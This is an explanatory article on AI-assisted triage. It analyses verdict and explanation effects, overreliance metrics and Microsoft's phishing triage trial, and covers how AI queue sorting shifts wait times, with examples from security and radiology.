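# Do AI explanations help human analysts? Verdicts, explanations and queue prioritisation in AI-assisted triage

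## What AI-assisted triage is and how its results are measured

AI-assisted triage is the use of artificial intelligence to help people decide which items in a queue need attention, how soon, and which ones to close. The queue may hold security alerts, medical scans, incident reports or benefit applications. The AI gives each item a verdict, such as malicious or not malicious, and many recent products add an explanation, a short text or other display that gives reasons for the verdict. An analyst, such as a security specialist, radiologist or caseworker, then makes the final decision.

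Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, widely use AI tools. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow.

AI triage appeals to security teams because detection rules that miss few attacks produce many false alarms, while the number of analysts stays the same. The degree of overload varies by organisation. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median at roughly 100 alerts a day, cites reports of well over ten thousand, and notes that no standard benchmark exists. At ten minutes each, 100 alerts occupy two analysts for a full day, and 1,000 alerts occupy about 21. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that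 analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole classes of alert, or by skimming according to severity score. The alternative to an AI tool is therefore often a hurried human review or no review at all.

### One email and four interventions

Suppose an office worker gets a message asking her to confirm her password, finds it odd, and presses the report button in Outlook. Her employer uses Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, which began as a tool for handling phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Her report creates an alert, which starts the agent. The agent assigns the alert to itself, examines the email and reaches a verdict. It closes the alert if the verdict is "false alarm" and leaves the case open for an analyst if the verdict is "malicious". Either way, it adds an explanation to the case file, along with a diagram of the steps that led to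 the verdict. The analyst can use the verdicts to move likely attacks to the top of the list, then read the explanation, check the evidence, and change the classification if it seems wrong.

AI-assisted triage includes four separate interventions. Sorting changes the order in which analysts see items, but they still see all of them. Filtering closes items on the AI's verdict, so no analyst sees them. The third intervention is the verdict itself, which researchers can show on its own (a bare verdict), and the fourth is the explanation.

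When a product includes all four features, a before-and-after comparison cannot show which one worked. Suppose a team installs it and finds twice as many phishing emails per hour. Filtering alone could have caused the increase, because analysts no longer open the harmless messages that used to fill most of their day. Sorting alone could have caused it for the first hour of each shift, by moving the real cases to the top of the queue and leaving fewer for later. Accurate verdicts could also have caused it. The explanations may have helped a lot, had no effect, or slowed analysts down while gains from the other features outweighed the delay.

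The effects of verdicts, explanations and queue order don't simply add up. Ndichu and colleagues describe alert screening as a pipeline in which filtering shapes the queue that later stages receive. An explanation of why an email is harmless does little for an analyst if the filter has already closed that email. To separate the effects, a researcher has to give different parts to different groups of analysts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) did this by giving one group the AI's queue order without its verdicts.

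The numbers that security teams usually keep don't help measure the results of AI-assisted triage. Crowley found that the number of incidents handled has been the most reported measure for ten years running. A filter that closed everything, including real attacks, would greatly increase that count.

Sorting and filtering save time when the verdicts are good but do damage when they are bad. Explanations are meant to help analysts catch the bad ones. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe the intuition that a person who sees a faulty explanation will look harder at the verdict behind it. Suppose an email is judged malicious because it links to an unfamiliar website, and the explanation gives that reason. An analyst who recognises the site as the company's own payroll provider will see the mistake. A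 good explanation might also save time by pointing to the one piece of evidence worth checking. But analysts may not check it, and checking may take no less effort than judging the email from scratch.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Take 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are malicious. The share of real cases in a queue is its base rate, here 12%, about what Bono found in a sample of emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Let an imaginary AI classify them all:

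| | Verdict: malicious | Verdict: not malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails | 108 true positives | 12 false negatives | 120 |
| Harmless emails | 72 false positives | 808 true negatives | 880 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

A true positive is a real case that the AI flags, and a false negative is one that it misses. A false positive is a harmless item that the AI flags, and a true negative is one that it passes over.

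Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 916 of 1,000, or 91.6%. That is only 3.6 percentage points higher than the 88% a program would score by declaring every email harmless. Two other measures, precision and recall, leave out the large number of true negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases, here 108 of 180, or 60%. Recall is the share of real cases that the AI flags, here 108 of 120, or 90%. An analyst who opens only the flagged emails will find that two in five are false alarms, and will miss one in ten of the attacks.

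F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / 1.50 = 0.72

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an AI cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. That strategy has perfect recall, 12% precision and an F1 of 0.21. But F1 gives a missed attack and a false alarm the same weight, which few security teams would do, and it can rise even when recall falls.

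Filtering requires two more measures. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports the share of alerts that reach an analyst (18% in this example) and the share of dismissed alerts that are benign (808 of 820, or 98.5%). Both figures look very good here, even though 12 attacks were dismissed. The paper warns that a system could cut the share of alerts reaching an analyst to zero by dismissing every alert and missing every attack.

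Precision depends on the base rate. If the same AI handles a queue in which only 1% of emails are malicious, and makes errors at the same rates as before, then out of 1,000 emails it flags 9 of the 10 malicious ones and 81 of the 990 harmless ones. Recall is still 90%, but precision drops from 60% to 10%. Real queues can have far lower base rates. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, this AI would raise about 900 false alarms for each attack it caught. A precision figure reported without its base rate is therefore of very little use for predicting precision in another queue.

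Once analysts are involved, terms such as "true positive" can refer to either of two tables, one for the AI's verdicts and one for the final decisions. The organisation's results depend on the second. Microsoft's product adds to the confusion by labelling an alert "True Positive" as soon as the agent classifies it as malicious, before any person has confirmed it. In the table above, 72 of the 180 emails with that label would be harmless.

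### Following the AI and judging the AI

The difference between the two tables depends on how analysts treat the verdicts. Reliance is how often the analyst's decision follows the AI's verdict, and overreliance is following a verdict that is wrong. Practitioners worry about overreliance. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres and found their concern shifting from false alarms to the attacks that staff will miss as they hand more of the work to language models.

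Discernment is an analyst's rate of reliance on correct verdicts minus their rate of reliance on wrong ones. An analyst who follows 90% of the correct verdicts and 90% of the wrong ones has a discernment of zero.

Reliance can rise while accuracy stays exactly where it was. Take 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong:

| | Correct verdicts followed (of 80) | Wrong verdicts followed (of 20) | Reliance | Correct decisions |
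|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 64 | 5 | 69% | 64 + 15 = 79 |
| Verdict with explanation | 72 | 13 | 85% | 72 + 7 = 79 |

With the explanation, the analyst accepts eight more correct verdicts and eight more wrong ones, so the gains and losses cancel. Discernment falls from 55 percentage points (80% minus 25%) to 25 (90% minus 65%). A study that measured only agreement would correctly report that explanations made people more willing to use the AI, but readers might mistake this for an improvement.

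*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people recruited online judged from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and some also saw a written explanation in a neutral or more persuasive style. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The result illustrates how reliance can rise without a significant gain in accuracy, but it is a weaker guide to how trained analysts would behave, because the participants were laypeople doing unfamiliar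 tasks.

Looking only at accuracy is the opposite mistake, because accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgement. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that is right 70% of the time and a person who can't tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones. If that person follows 70% of the verdicts at random, their expected accuracy is 58% (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3). If something persuades them to follow every verdict, their accuracy rises by 12 percentage points to 70%, though their judgement is no better. Conversely, a person who follows 70% of this AI's verdicts could have an accuracy anywhere between 40% and 100%, depending on which ones they follow. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment that showed people the separate outputs behind an AI's combined advice. They followed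 the advice more, which can improve accuracy when the AI is better than they are, but there was no reason to expect the display to help them spot wrong advice.

So both quantities are needed, and researchers have several names for them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for instance, uses terms from signal detection and separates the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and a general bias for or against taking it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, found several metrics for "appropriate" reliance, so comparing figures from different studies is risky.

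Reliance is also hard to measure, because an analyst who agrees with the AI that an email is malicious might have said so anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a stricter measure, in which people decide, see the advice, then decide again, and only cases where the first decision differed from the advice count. But this requires people to judge every item twice, and analysts working through a real queue seldom have time for that. Simple agreement rates are still useful for comparing randomly assigned groups. If one group agrees with the same verdicts more often than another, the likely reason is the difference in what they were shown.

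### Three things to compare with

Suppose people get 70 of those same 100 items right without AI, 79 with only the AI's verdict, and 79 with the verdict and an explanation. Accepting every verdict without review would get 80 right, which is the AI-alone baseline. These results can support three quite different headlines.

People given the AI and its explanations scored nine points higher than people working alone. This comparison can show that the whole package beats unaided work, but it can't show whether the explanations helped or whether the analysts used their judgement. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that where an AI is more accurate than people, blindly accepting its predictions is likely to do about as well as using explanations to evaluate them.

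The explanation has added nothing to accuracy compared with a bare verdict. This comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, provided that both groups see the same items and verdicts in the same order. It works best when the results are split into correct and wrong verdicts, since a single total can hide the kind of trade-off shown in the table above. A good AI may produce too few wrong verdicts for that split, so experimenters often insert some on purpose, known as seeded errors.

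With the analysts involved, accuracy is one point lower than with the AI alone. Schoeffer and colleagues use the word complementarity for cases where human involvement raises accuracy above the AI's own, and they show that people without any discernment cannot be expected to achieve it. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 30% of participants shown only a prediction beat the AI, as did 31% of those also given a neutral explanation and 23 to 24% of those given persuasive ones. The differences were not statistically significant, and with only 20 decisions per person, some participants surely beat the AI by luck.

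Accuracy below the AI-alone baseline doesn't settle whether to keep the analysts, because accuracy counts every error equally. An analyst who raises two extra false alarms but catches one serious attack lowers the score, yet may prevent severe damage to the company. If analysts don't improve accuracy, the case for paying for human review has to rest on the kind of errors they catch or on the need for someone to be accountable for the decision.

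The three comparisons can also be made for speed, but the results depend on when timing starts. Marusich and colleagues displayed each explanation word by word and started timing after the last word appeared, so their measurements excluded any reading people did before then. In a real queue, that reading takes up part of the analyst's shift.

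## A trial that separates the queue from the verdict: phishing triage at Microsoft

Bono's experiment comes closer than any other on AI-assisted triage to measuring the effects of the queue and the verdict separately. It tested an early version of Microsoft's triage agent, then called the Phishing Triage Agent. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

### Three groups, 25 emails each

The trial had 167 participants:

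| Group | Analysts | Queue order | Information about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Unsorted | None |
| Blind | 59 | The agent's | None |
| Aware | 56 | The agent's | Its verdict and explanation for each email, and a statement of its accuracy |

Of them, 58 reported more than three years' experience and 44 reported less than one. The Aware group had the fewest beginners (11, compared with 17 in Blind and 16 in Control), so Bono adjusted for experience when estimating the agent's effect on accuracy.

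Each analyst judged 25 emails on a survey page. A link on the page opened a read-only folder of evidence about the email, and the analyst then marked the email "malicious" or "not malicious". Blind and Control analysts saw identical pages. Aware analysts also saw the agent's verdict just above the question, but had to open a text file in the folder to read its explanation.

The explanations were a paragraph long. One, about a fake notice from the document-signing service DocuSign, pointed to the urgent wording and a link to a domain that wasn't DocuSign's. Another gave reasons for treating a marketing newsletter as harmless: the sender's domain and branding fitted, the email had an unsubscribe option, and it had no attachments. It also listed two reasons for suspicion, that the sender had never written before and that the domain's reputation was unknown.

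Five of the 25 emails (20%) were malicious, compared with 12% of the sample they came from. The agent's verdicts were right on 23 emails and wrong on two, with one seeded false positive and one seeded false negative. The agent therefore flagged five emails, of which four were malicious, and did not flag the other 20, of which one was malicious.

Pay depended on both speed and accuracy. A correct answer earned four points on a malicious email and one point on a harmless email. With five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones, an analyst who gave every email the same label, whichever it was, would score 20 out of 40. Bono ranked the analysts on points and on the time they took to finish, multiplied the two percentiles, and paid $85 to the top tenth, $70 to the next tenth and $55 to the tenth after that. Everyone else got $35 if they finished in good faith, or $15 for showing up if they didn't.

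### Where the figure of 6.5 comes from

Bono reports that Aware analysts found 6.5 times as many true positives per minute as Control analysts, or 3.1 times as many in a pessimistic case. F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Bono credits about 83% of the efficiency gain to the queue and 17% to awareness of the agent.

The 6.5 comes from a formula in the paper's appendix, which combines measurements from the trial with an assumption about which emails the analysts would open. It is not a count of what the groups found in their 25 emails, so it is not enough to conclude that sorting produced most of the improvement.

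For the Control group, the formula is:

true positives per minute = p × TPR / T(all)

Here p is the share of malicious emails in the original sample, TPR is the share of malicious emails that Control analysts recognised, and T(all) is their average time per email, with malicious and harmless emails weighted by how common each is in that sample. For the Aware group it is:

true positives per minute = π × α / T(flagged)

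Here π is the agent's precision, α is the share of the agent's true positives that Aware analysts confirmed, and T(flagged) is those analysts' average time on an email the agent flagged. The first formula covers the whole queue, while the second covers only the flagged emails, as if the agent had already closed the rest.

Dividing the second rate by the first gives three factors:

ratio = (π / p) × (α / TPR) × (T(all) / T(flagged))

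In a simplified example, 12 of 100 reported emails are malicious and the agent flags exactly those 12. A Control analyst opens all 100 and recognises about 82% of the attacks, or roughly ten. An Aware analyst opens only the 12 flagged emails and confirms about 88% of them, or between ten and eleven. The first factor is therefore 1 / 0.12, or 8.3, and the second is 0.88 / 0.82, or about 1.07, so their product is 8.9. For the result to be 6.5, the Aware analyst has to spend about 1.4 times as long on each email opened. That is plausible, since Bono found that analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails.

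Most of the 6.5 therefore comes from the agent's precision and the base rate, which Bono could have calculated without recruiting any analysts. The figure is also sensitive to both. If one in five flagged emails were a false alarm, as in the trial's own queues, the first factor would fall from 8.3 to 6.7. At 50% precision, it would fall to 4.2.

The agent's recall has no effect on the result, because the appendix defines a symbol for it but does not use it in the calculation. An agent that flagged one blatant attack and closed 11 others would score the same as an agent that flagged all 12, if analysts confirmed the flagged emails equally often and equally fast. The formula measures the yield per minute of analyst time, which matters to a manager allocating staff, but it does not penalise missed attacks.

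Recalculating the 6.5 from the paper's rounded averages gives roughly 7.6. The published averages group emails by whether they were malicious, while the formula needs separate times for emails that the agent flagged correctly and incorrectly. The Aware group's average for malicious emails therefore includes the seeded false negative, which the formula leaves out. If analysts spent less time on that email because its verdict was "not malicious", the average would understate the time they spent on flagged attacks and make them look more productive than they were. That would explain at least why the recalculated figure is higher.

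The table of times also has a labelling error. It gives times per email in seconds, but the numbers are far too small for someone who has to open a folder and look through the evidence. They make sense only as minutes. The ratio is the same in either unit.

### What the 83% and the 17% refer to

All three groups judged all 25 emails, so sorting could only move the attacks earlier in the queue. The first five emails in the agent's order included four of the five attacks, so an analyst who stopped there would have seen most of the attacks after opening a fifth of the emails.

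The 83% therefore measures the calculated benefit of filtering, or opening only flagged emails. Even if the agent's ordering had made no difference, and Blind analysts had been exactly as fast and accurate as Control analysts, the formula would still make them 8.3 times as productive with a perfectly precise agent. A team that uses the agent to sort emails but still reviews every one should not expect five-sixths of the reported gain.

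The remaining 17% is closer to a measured effect of what analysts saw, because the Blind and Aware groups had the same queue order. But only the Aware group got the verdict, the explanation and the statement of accuracy, and any of these could have produced the difference. Perhaps the one-word verdict saved analysts most of the time and few of them opened the text file, or perhaps the explanations helped them see where to look and a bare verdict would have achieved little. The paper's abstract describes the agent's "verdict explanations" as a significant driver of efficiency, but the trial cannot support that claim about explanations in particular, because no group saw verdicts without them.

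### The two seeded errors

The seeded false negative was an attack with the verdict "not malicious". Control analysts, who didn't see that verdict, missed it 17% of the time, about as often as they missed the other attacks, so it wasn't an unusually hard email. Aware analysts missed it 46% of the time, or about 26 of the 56 people in the group. Most of those 26 would probably have caught the attack without the agent.

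Aware analysts did no worse than Control on the seeded false positive, so they did not make the opposite mistake more often. Bono concludes that they weren't rubber-stamping the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and the extra time they spent on malicious emails supports this. They seem to have investigated further when the verdict was "malicious" and moved on when it wasn't. The queue order may have encouraged this, since the missed attack came after the flagged emails, among those the agent had labelled not malicious.

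Moving on was usually the right choice, because each queue contained 19 correct verdicts of "not malicious" and one wrong one. On the correct ones, Aware analysts gave the same answer as the agent roughly 20 percentage points more often than Control analysts, who did not see its verdicts. On the wrong one, the difference was 29 points. Accuracy rose because most of the verdicts were correct, but discernment on these emails did not improve and may have fallen.

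Bono recommends a "resolve-benign" policy, under which analysts stop reviewing emails that the agent classifies as harmless. Analysts mostly agree with those verdicts, and checking them takes time that they could spend on likely attacks. The agent's recall was 100% in the original sample, so reviewers had no missed attacks to find.

The same result can support the opposite policy, because even careless review caught 54% of the seeded false negatives and filtering would have caught none. Which policy is better depends on how many attacks the agent misses in practice, how much damage a missed attack does, and what else the analysts would do with the time. The trial set the first artificially, at one attack in five, and did not measure the other two. Bono's statement that resolve-benign strikes an "optimal balance" therefore goes beyond the evidence. Perfect recall on one sample also does not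 guarantee perfect recall later. Microsoft's launch post, *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), describes attackers who keep changing their wording and tactics to get past defences.

### Analysts compared with the agent alone

Bono compares analysts who had the agent with analysts who did not. The paper's results also allow a comparison with the AI-alone baseline, because they include the analysts' accuracy on each kind of email: attacks that the agent flagged, attacks that it missed, and harmless emails that it classified correctly or incorrectly. Weighting those rates by the number of each kind in the queue gives approximate results for all 25 emails:

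| | Accuracy | Attacks caught (of 5) | False alarms (of 20) | F1 | Points (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 68% | 4.1 | 7.1 | 0.51 | 29 |
| Aware | 83% | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0.66 | 33 |
| Agent alone | 92% | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 35 |

The agent clearly improved accuracy, which was 15 percentage points higher in the Aware group than in Control. The whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. Aware analysts called about three of the 20 harmless emails malicious, compared with about seven for Control analysts. Both groups caught practically the same number of attacks, because Aware analysts did slightly better on the four attacks the agent had flagged but much worse on the one it had missed.

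The Aware group's F1 of 0.66 in this table is far below the 0.93 that Bono reports, although the two figures for Control are close (0.51 and 0.53). The group cannot have scored 0.93 on the full queue, because with 17% of 25 answers wrong, F1 would be at most about 0.70 even if analysts had caught every attack. But if analysts see only flagged emails, confirm 88% of the attacks and raise almost no false alarms, F1 is about 0.93. The reported gain in accuracy, like the gain in speed, therefore seems to apply to a filtered queue.

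Accepting every verdict would have scored 92%, nine percentage points above the average Aware analyst. That 92% reflects Bono's choice to seed two errors in 25 emails, but analysts would not obviously compare better without those errors. In the original sample, the agent flagged every attack, and analysts then dismissed 12% of them as harmless, reducing recall from 100% to 88%.

Analysts who check malicious verdicts instead of rubber-stamping them will reject some false alarms, as intended, but these analysts also rejected about one in eight correct verdicts. An organisation could reduce these mistaken rejections by making it harder to dismiss a flagged email than to confirm it, for example by requiring a second opinion, but the trial did not test such a rule.

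The pay scheme makes the analysts' independence more surprising. An Aware analyst who copied all 25 verdicts without opening a folder would have scored 35 points, two more than the group's average, and finished in a couple of minutes. Because pay was based on speed multiplied by accuracy, this was probably the most profitable strategy. Yet on average the analysts did not copy the agent's verdicts, even though they could see a statement of its accuracy. Perhaps they didn't believe the statement, expected to do better themselves, or felt that they ought to do the job. The temptation to copy might be weaker in an ordinary workplace, where nobody pays a bonus for finishing first, or it might be stronger because new work keeps arriving.

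### From the trial to the product

The agent filters reported emails for customers, and according to the launch post, more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations are false alarms. The formula's assumption therefore describes the product fairly well, and 6.5 may be a reasonable estimate of how much more each minute of an analyst's time yields when the agent is as precise as it was on Bono's sample. But the assumption poorly describes what the participants did, and the estimate doesn't apply to an organisation that wants people to look at every reported email.

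Microsoft's announcements have turned the estimate into several different claims. The agent went on general sale on 18 November 2025, one day after the paper appeared, and the announcement, *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (JeffreyPinkston, 2025), listed "6.5X more malicious alerts" among the early results. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026) credited the agent with identifying 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone. That would be impossible in this trial, because control analysts caught about 4.1 of the five attacks in each queue, and catching all five would have been only 1.2 times as many.

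Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) presents the result as a gain in speed, citing the trial for the claim that analysts detected malicious emails "up to 550% faster". A rate 6.5 times as high is an increase of 550%, but analysts spent longer on each malicious email. The time saved came from harmless emails that, in the calculation, they never opened. A reader could easily take "faster" to mean that analysts needed less time to recognise an attack.

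In a March 2026 post for a security conference, Microsoft (2026) attributed the 6.5 figure and a 77% improvement in accuracy to "independent" randomised studies. The analysts were randomly assigned, which protects the comparison between groups from many kinds of bias. But Bono, who designed the tasks, chose the measures and wrote the paper, works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. This matters for the choice of headline figure, because the same data could have produced a paper about a 15-point rise in accuracy and no increase in attacks caught. Bono's employment is not a reason to dismiss the results, and the paper includes enough detail for readers to discover that the agent alone outperformed the people using it.

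A companion trial from the same company shows how much the phishing trial gains from its extra group and seeded errors. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) gave 162 administrators four tasks involving the rules that control who may sign in to an organisation's systems. About half had suggestions from an AI agent, and the pay scale was the same as in the phishing trial. Total scores were 48% higher with the agent, and it saved 43% of the time after an adjustment for accuracy. For some tasks, Bono and colleagues estimated how much longer unaided administrators would have needed to match the scores of those with the agent. The phishing trial's formula lacks this adjustment, which guards against mistaking people who give up early for people who work fast.

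But the companion trial had only two groups, so it can measure only the effect of the whole package. Its largest gain came on a task that asked administrators to spot missing security policies, where average F1 rose from 0.15 to 0.46. The agent may have helped them understand what was missing, or they may have copied its list. The trial did not measure overreliance, a limitation stated in the paper. In the phishing trial, one planted error per queue was enough to show that a wrong verdict of "not malicious" nearly tripled the rate at which analysts missed an attack.

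## Sorting the queue: who waits less and who waits longer

In the phishing trial, every email was already waiting when the analyst started. In a working queue, new items keep arriving, and each one placed ahead of others makes them wait longer. Sorting changes neither the number of items nor the analyst's speed, so it mostly moves waiting time from some items to others. This is worthwhile if the items at the front are urgent and somebody acts on them sooner as a result.

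### Two classes and one analyst

Suppose one analyst always takes flagged items before unflagged ones, in order of arrival within each class, and finishes the item in hand before turning to a new one. If items arrive at random, the average waits are:

W1 = W0 / (1 − ρ1)

W2 = W0 / ((1 − ρ1)(1 − ρ))

W1 is the wait for a flagged item and W2 the wait for an unflagged one, both from arrival until the analyst opens it. ρ (rho) is the share of the analyst's time that the whole queue takes, calculated as arrivals per hour multiplied by the average handling time in hours. It has to be below 1, or the backlog grows for ever. ρ1 is the share that flagged items take. W0 is the average time a new arrival waits for the analyst to finish the current item, counting zero if the analyst is free. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues,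 2025) gives a version for any number of classes.

A flagged item waits for the item already being reviewed (W0) and for the flagged items ahead of it, which take ρ1 × W1 on average. So W1 = W0 + ρ1W1, which rearranges to the first formula above. An unflagged item waits for everything already in the queue and for flagged items that arrive later and overtake it, so its wait has a second factor in the denominator. Without sorting, every item waits W0 / (1 − ρ) on average.

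In a queue with 10 arrivals an hour and an analyst who can complete 12, the average item takes five minutes and ρ is 10/12, or 0.83. If handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones, W0 is 4.2 minutes and the first-come wait is 25 minutes.

Now suppose an AI flags items as urgent. One item in ten is urgent, and the AI has 90% recall, which medical papers call sensitivity. Its specificity, the share of non-urgent items it leaves unflagged, is also 90%. Each hour it flags, on average, 0.9 urgent items and 0.9 non-urgent ones, or 18% of the ten that arrive, so ρ1 is 0.15. Flagged items wait 4.2 / 0.85, or about 5 minutes, and unflagged items wait about 29 minutes.

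Urgent items are in both groups because the AI misses some of them. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, weight the two waits by the AI's sensitivity. Here, that gives urgent items an average wait of 0.9 × 4.9 + 0.1 × 29.4, or about 7 minutes, down from 25 without the AI. But the one urgent item in ten that the AI misses waits about four minutes longer than it would have otherwise.

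The average wait over all items is still exactly 25 minutes. Each hour, one urgent item waits about 18 minutes less and nine others wait about two minutes longer each. The average stays the same only if flagged and unflagged items take equally long to handle. Putting quick items first would lower it, as Thompson and colleagues point out, and putting slow ones first would raise it. Security teams may see it rise, since analysts in the phishing trial who had the agent spent longer on malicious emails.

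The size of the benefit depends on how busy the analyst is and how much the AI flags:

| Queue | Arrivals per hour | Share flagged | First-come wait (minutes) | Flagged items | Unflagged items, including missed urgent ones | Urgent items on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 4 | 18% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Example above | 10 | 18% | 25 | 4.9 | 29 | 7.4 |
| Nearly full | 11 | 18% | 55 | 5.5 | 66 | 12 |
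| Most items flagged | 10 | 73% | 25 | 11 | 64 | 11 |
| All items flagged | 10 | 100% | 25 | 25 | none | 25 |

In the quiet queue, sorting saves an urgent item less than 40 seconds, because other items are seldom waiting ahead of it. Thompson and colleagues find the same pattern for a radiologist who takes ten minutes per scan. Sorting saves about 2 minutes when scans fill 30% of the radiologist's time and about an hour when they fill 80%. The hour must be too high, since their baseline formula gives a wait of only 40 minutes at that load when scans are read in order of arrival, but a busy department clearly gains far more than a quiet one.

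The fourth row shows what happens when a cautious manager lowers the AI's threshold until it catches 99% of urgent items but also flags 70% of the others. Urgent items wait 11 minutes on average instead of 7, because they share the fast lane with many false alarms. The AI misses far fewer urgent items, but each one it misses waits more than an hour.

These figures assume that the analyst finishes each case before starting another. If the analyst interrupted other work for each flagged item, as Thompson and colleagues assume, flagged items in the main example would wait less than a minute and the others about 30 minutes. That calculation leaves out the time needed to get back into an interrupted case, which can take a while in an investigation.

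### The items at the back

The average wait can be short even when a few waits are very long. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, looked for such waits by simulating the radiology department at Hamburg's university hospital. They based the timing of arrivals and reports on 1,408 real examinations and generated about a million chest X-rays over 11,000 simulated days. An AI checked each X-ray for eight findings and prioritised it by the most urgent one it detected. Pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, ranked first.

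| Minutes from X-ray to report | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal X-ray, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 |
| AI order | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 |
| AI order, lower threshold | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 |
| AI order with a maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 |
| Order from a perfect AI | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 |

The AI missed 18% of the pneumothoraces, and the missed cases with no other detected finding went to the back of the queue with the normal X-rays. Lowering the threshold cut the misses to 5%, but the longest wait grew, as would be expected when more X-rays are wrongly flagged.

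Baltruschat and colleagues had more success with a maximum-wait rule. Once an X-ray has waited longer than a set limit, it goes to the front of the list, whatever the AI's verdict. The rule works without anyone knowing which items the AI has missed, and it added only three minutes to the average pneumothorax patient's wait. But the longest wait was still about an hour and a half longer than under first come, first served, so the rule didn't restore the safety of the old system. The longest wait is also an unreliable measure, because it is a single value out of roughly 38,000 simulated waits. The limit has to be set carefully too, because if a backlog pushes most items past it, they all get top priority and the AI's order is lost.

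Urgent items can also end up at the back of the queue because the AI wasn't designed to detect them. Mastrianni and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration modelled a queue of brain scans with an AI that flagged strokes caused by a blocked large artery, but none that flagged subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull. Each scan took 30 minutes to read on average, and the radiologist was busy 80% of the time. Patients with a blocked artery saved the most time when the AI wrongly flagged about a fifth of the scans it checked that showed no blockage. At that setting, patients with a haemorrhage waited up to 15 minutes longer than without the AI. With still more false alarms, patients with a blocked artery saved less time, and the delay for those with a haemorrhage grew to about 50 minutes.

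A security team that moves only its phishing alerts to the top of the queue should expect alerts about stolen passwords to wait longer if the same analysts handle both. The phishing tool's statistics would not show this delay, because they cover only phishing alerts.

### Faster reports in hospitals

Radiology has the most direct evidence on queue sorting, though much of it is weak. In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) found many single-hospital evaluations, feasibility studies and simulations, but fewer reports from routine use.

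Cotena, Ayobi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, had three radiologists read the same chest scans twice, a month apart, once in random order and once with the AI's suspected aortic dissections (tears in the body's main artery) at the top. The average time until a radiologist confirmed a dissection that the AI had flagged fell from 15.8 to 5.1 minutes. Because all the scans were waiting at the start, the effect of sorting is easy to estimate. Moving 33 scans to the front of a list of 95, at the original 21 seconds per scan, would cut their average time from about 17 minutes to 6. The radiologists also read faster in the second session, at 14 seconds per scan, which alone would have cut the average from 17 minutes to about 11. Sorting therefore probably accounted for most of the reduction, but in a queue where more than a third of patients had a dissection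 and no new scans arrived. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI.

A larger study reports greater time savings, but they are harder to attribute. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays in an order set by AI, with draft reports generated from the AI's findings. The median time from the start of a session to the finished report fell from 563 to 19 minutes for critical X-rays, and from 672 to 64 minutes for normal ones.

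Sorting alone can't have sped up reporting of the normal X-rays, because it moved them to the back of the queue. The drafting tool must have helped, since the median time spent on each report fell from two minutes to about half a minute. The times recorded in the first session also seem to include periods when nobody was reading these X-rays. If the radiologists shared the work evenly, each had about 132 X-rays, which would take less than nine hours even at four minutes each. But a quarter of the X-rays in that session took more than 19 hours to be reported.

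The gap between critical and normal X-rays is better evidence for sorting. Their reporting times did not differ significantly in the first session, but in the second, critical X-rays were reported about 45 minutes earlier than normal ones. However, only 28 X-rays were critical, and Sridharan and colleagues did not follow the patients, so their study doesn't show whether earlier reports led to earlier treatment.

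### Earlier treatment and better outcomes

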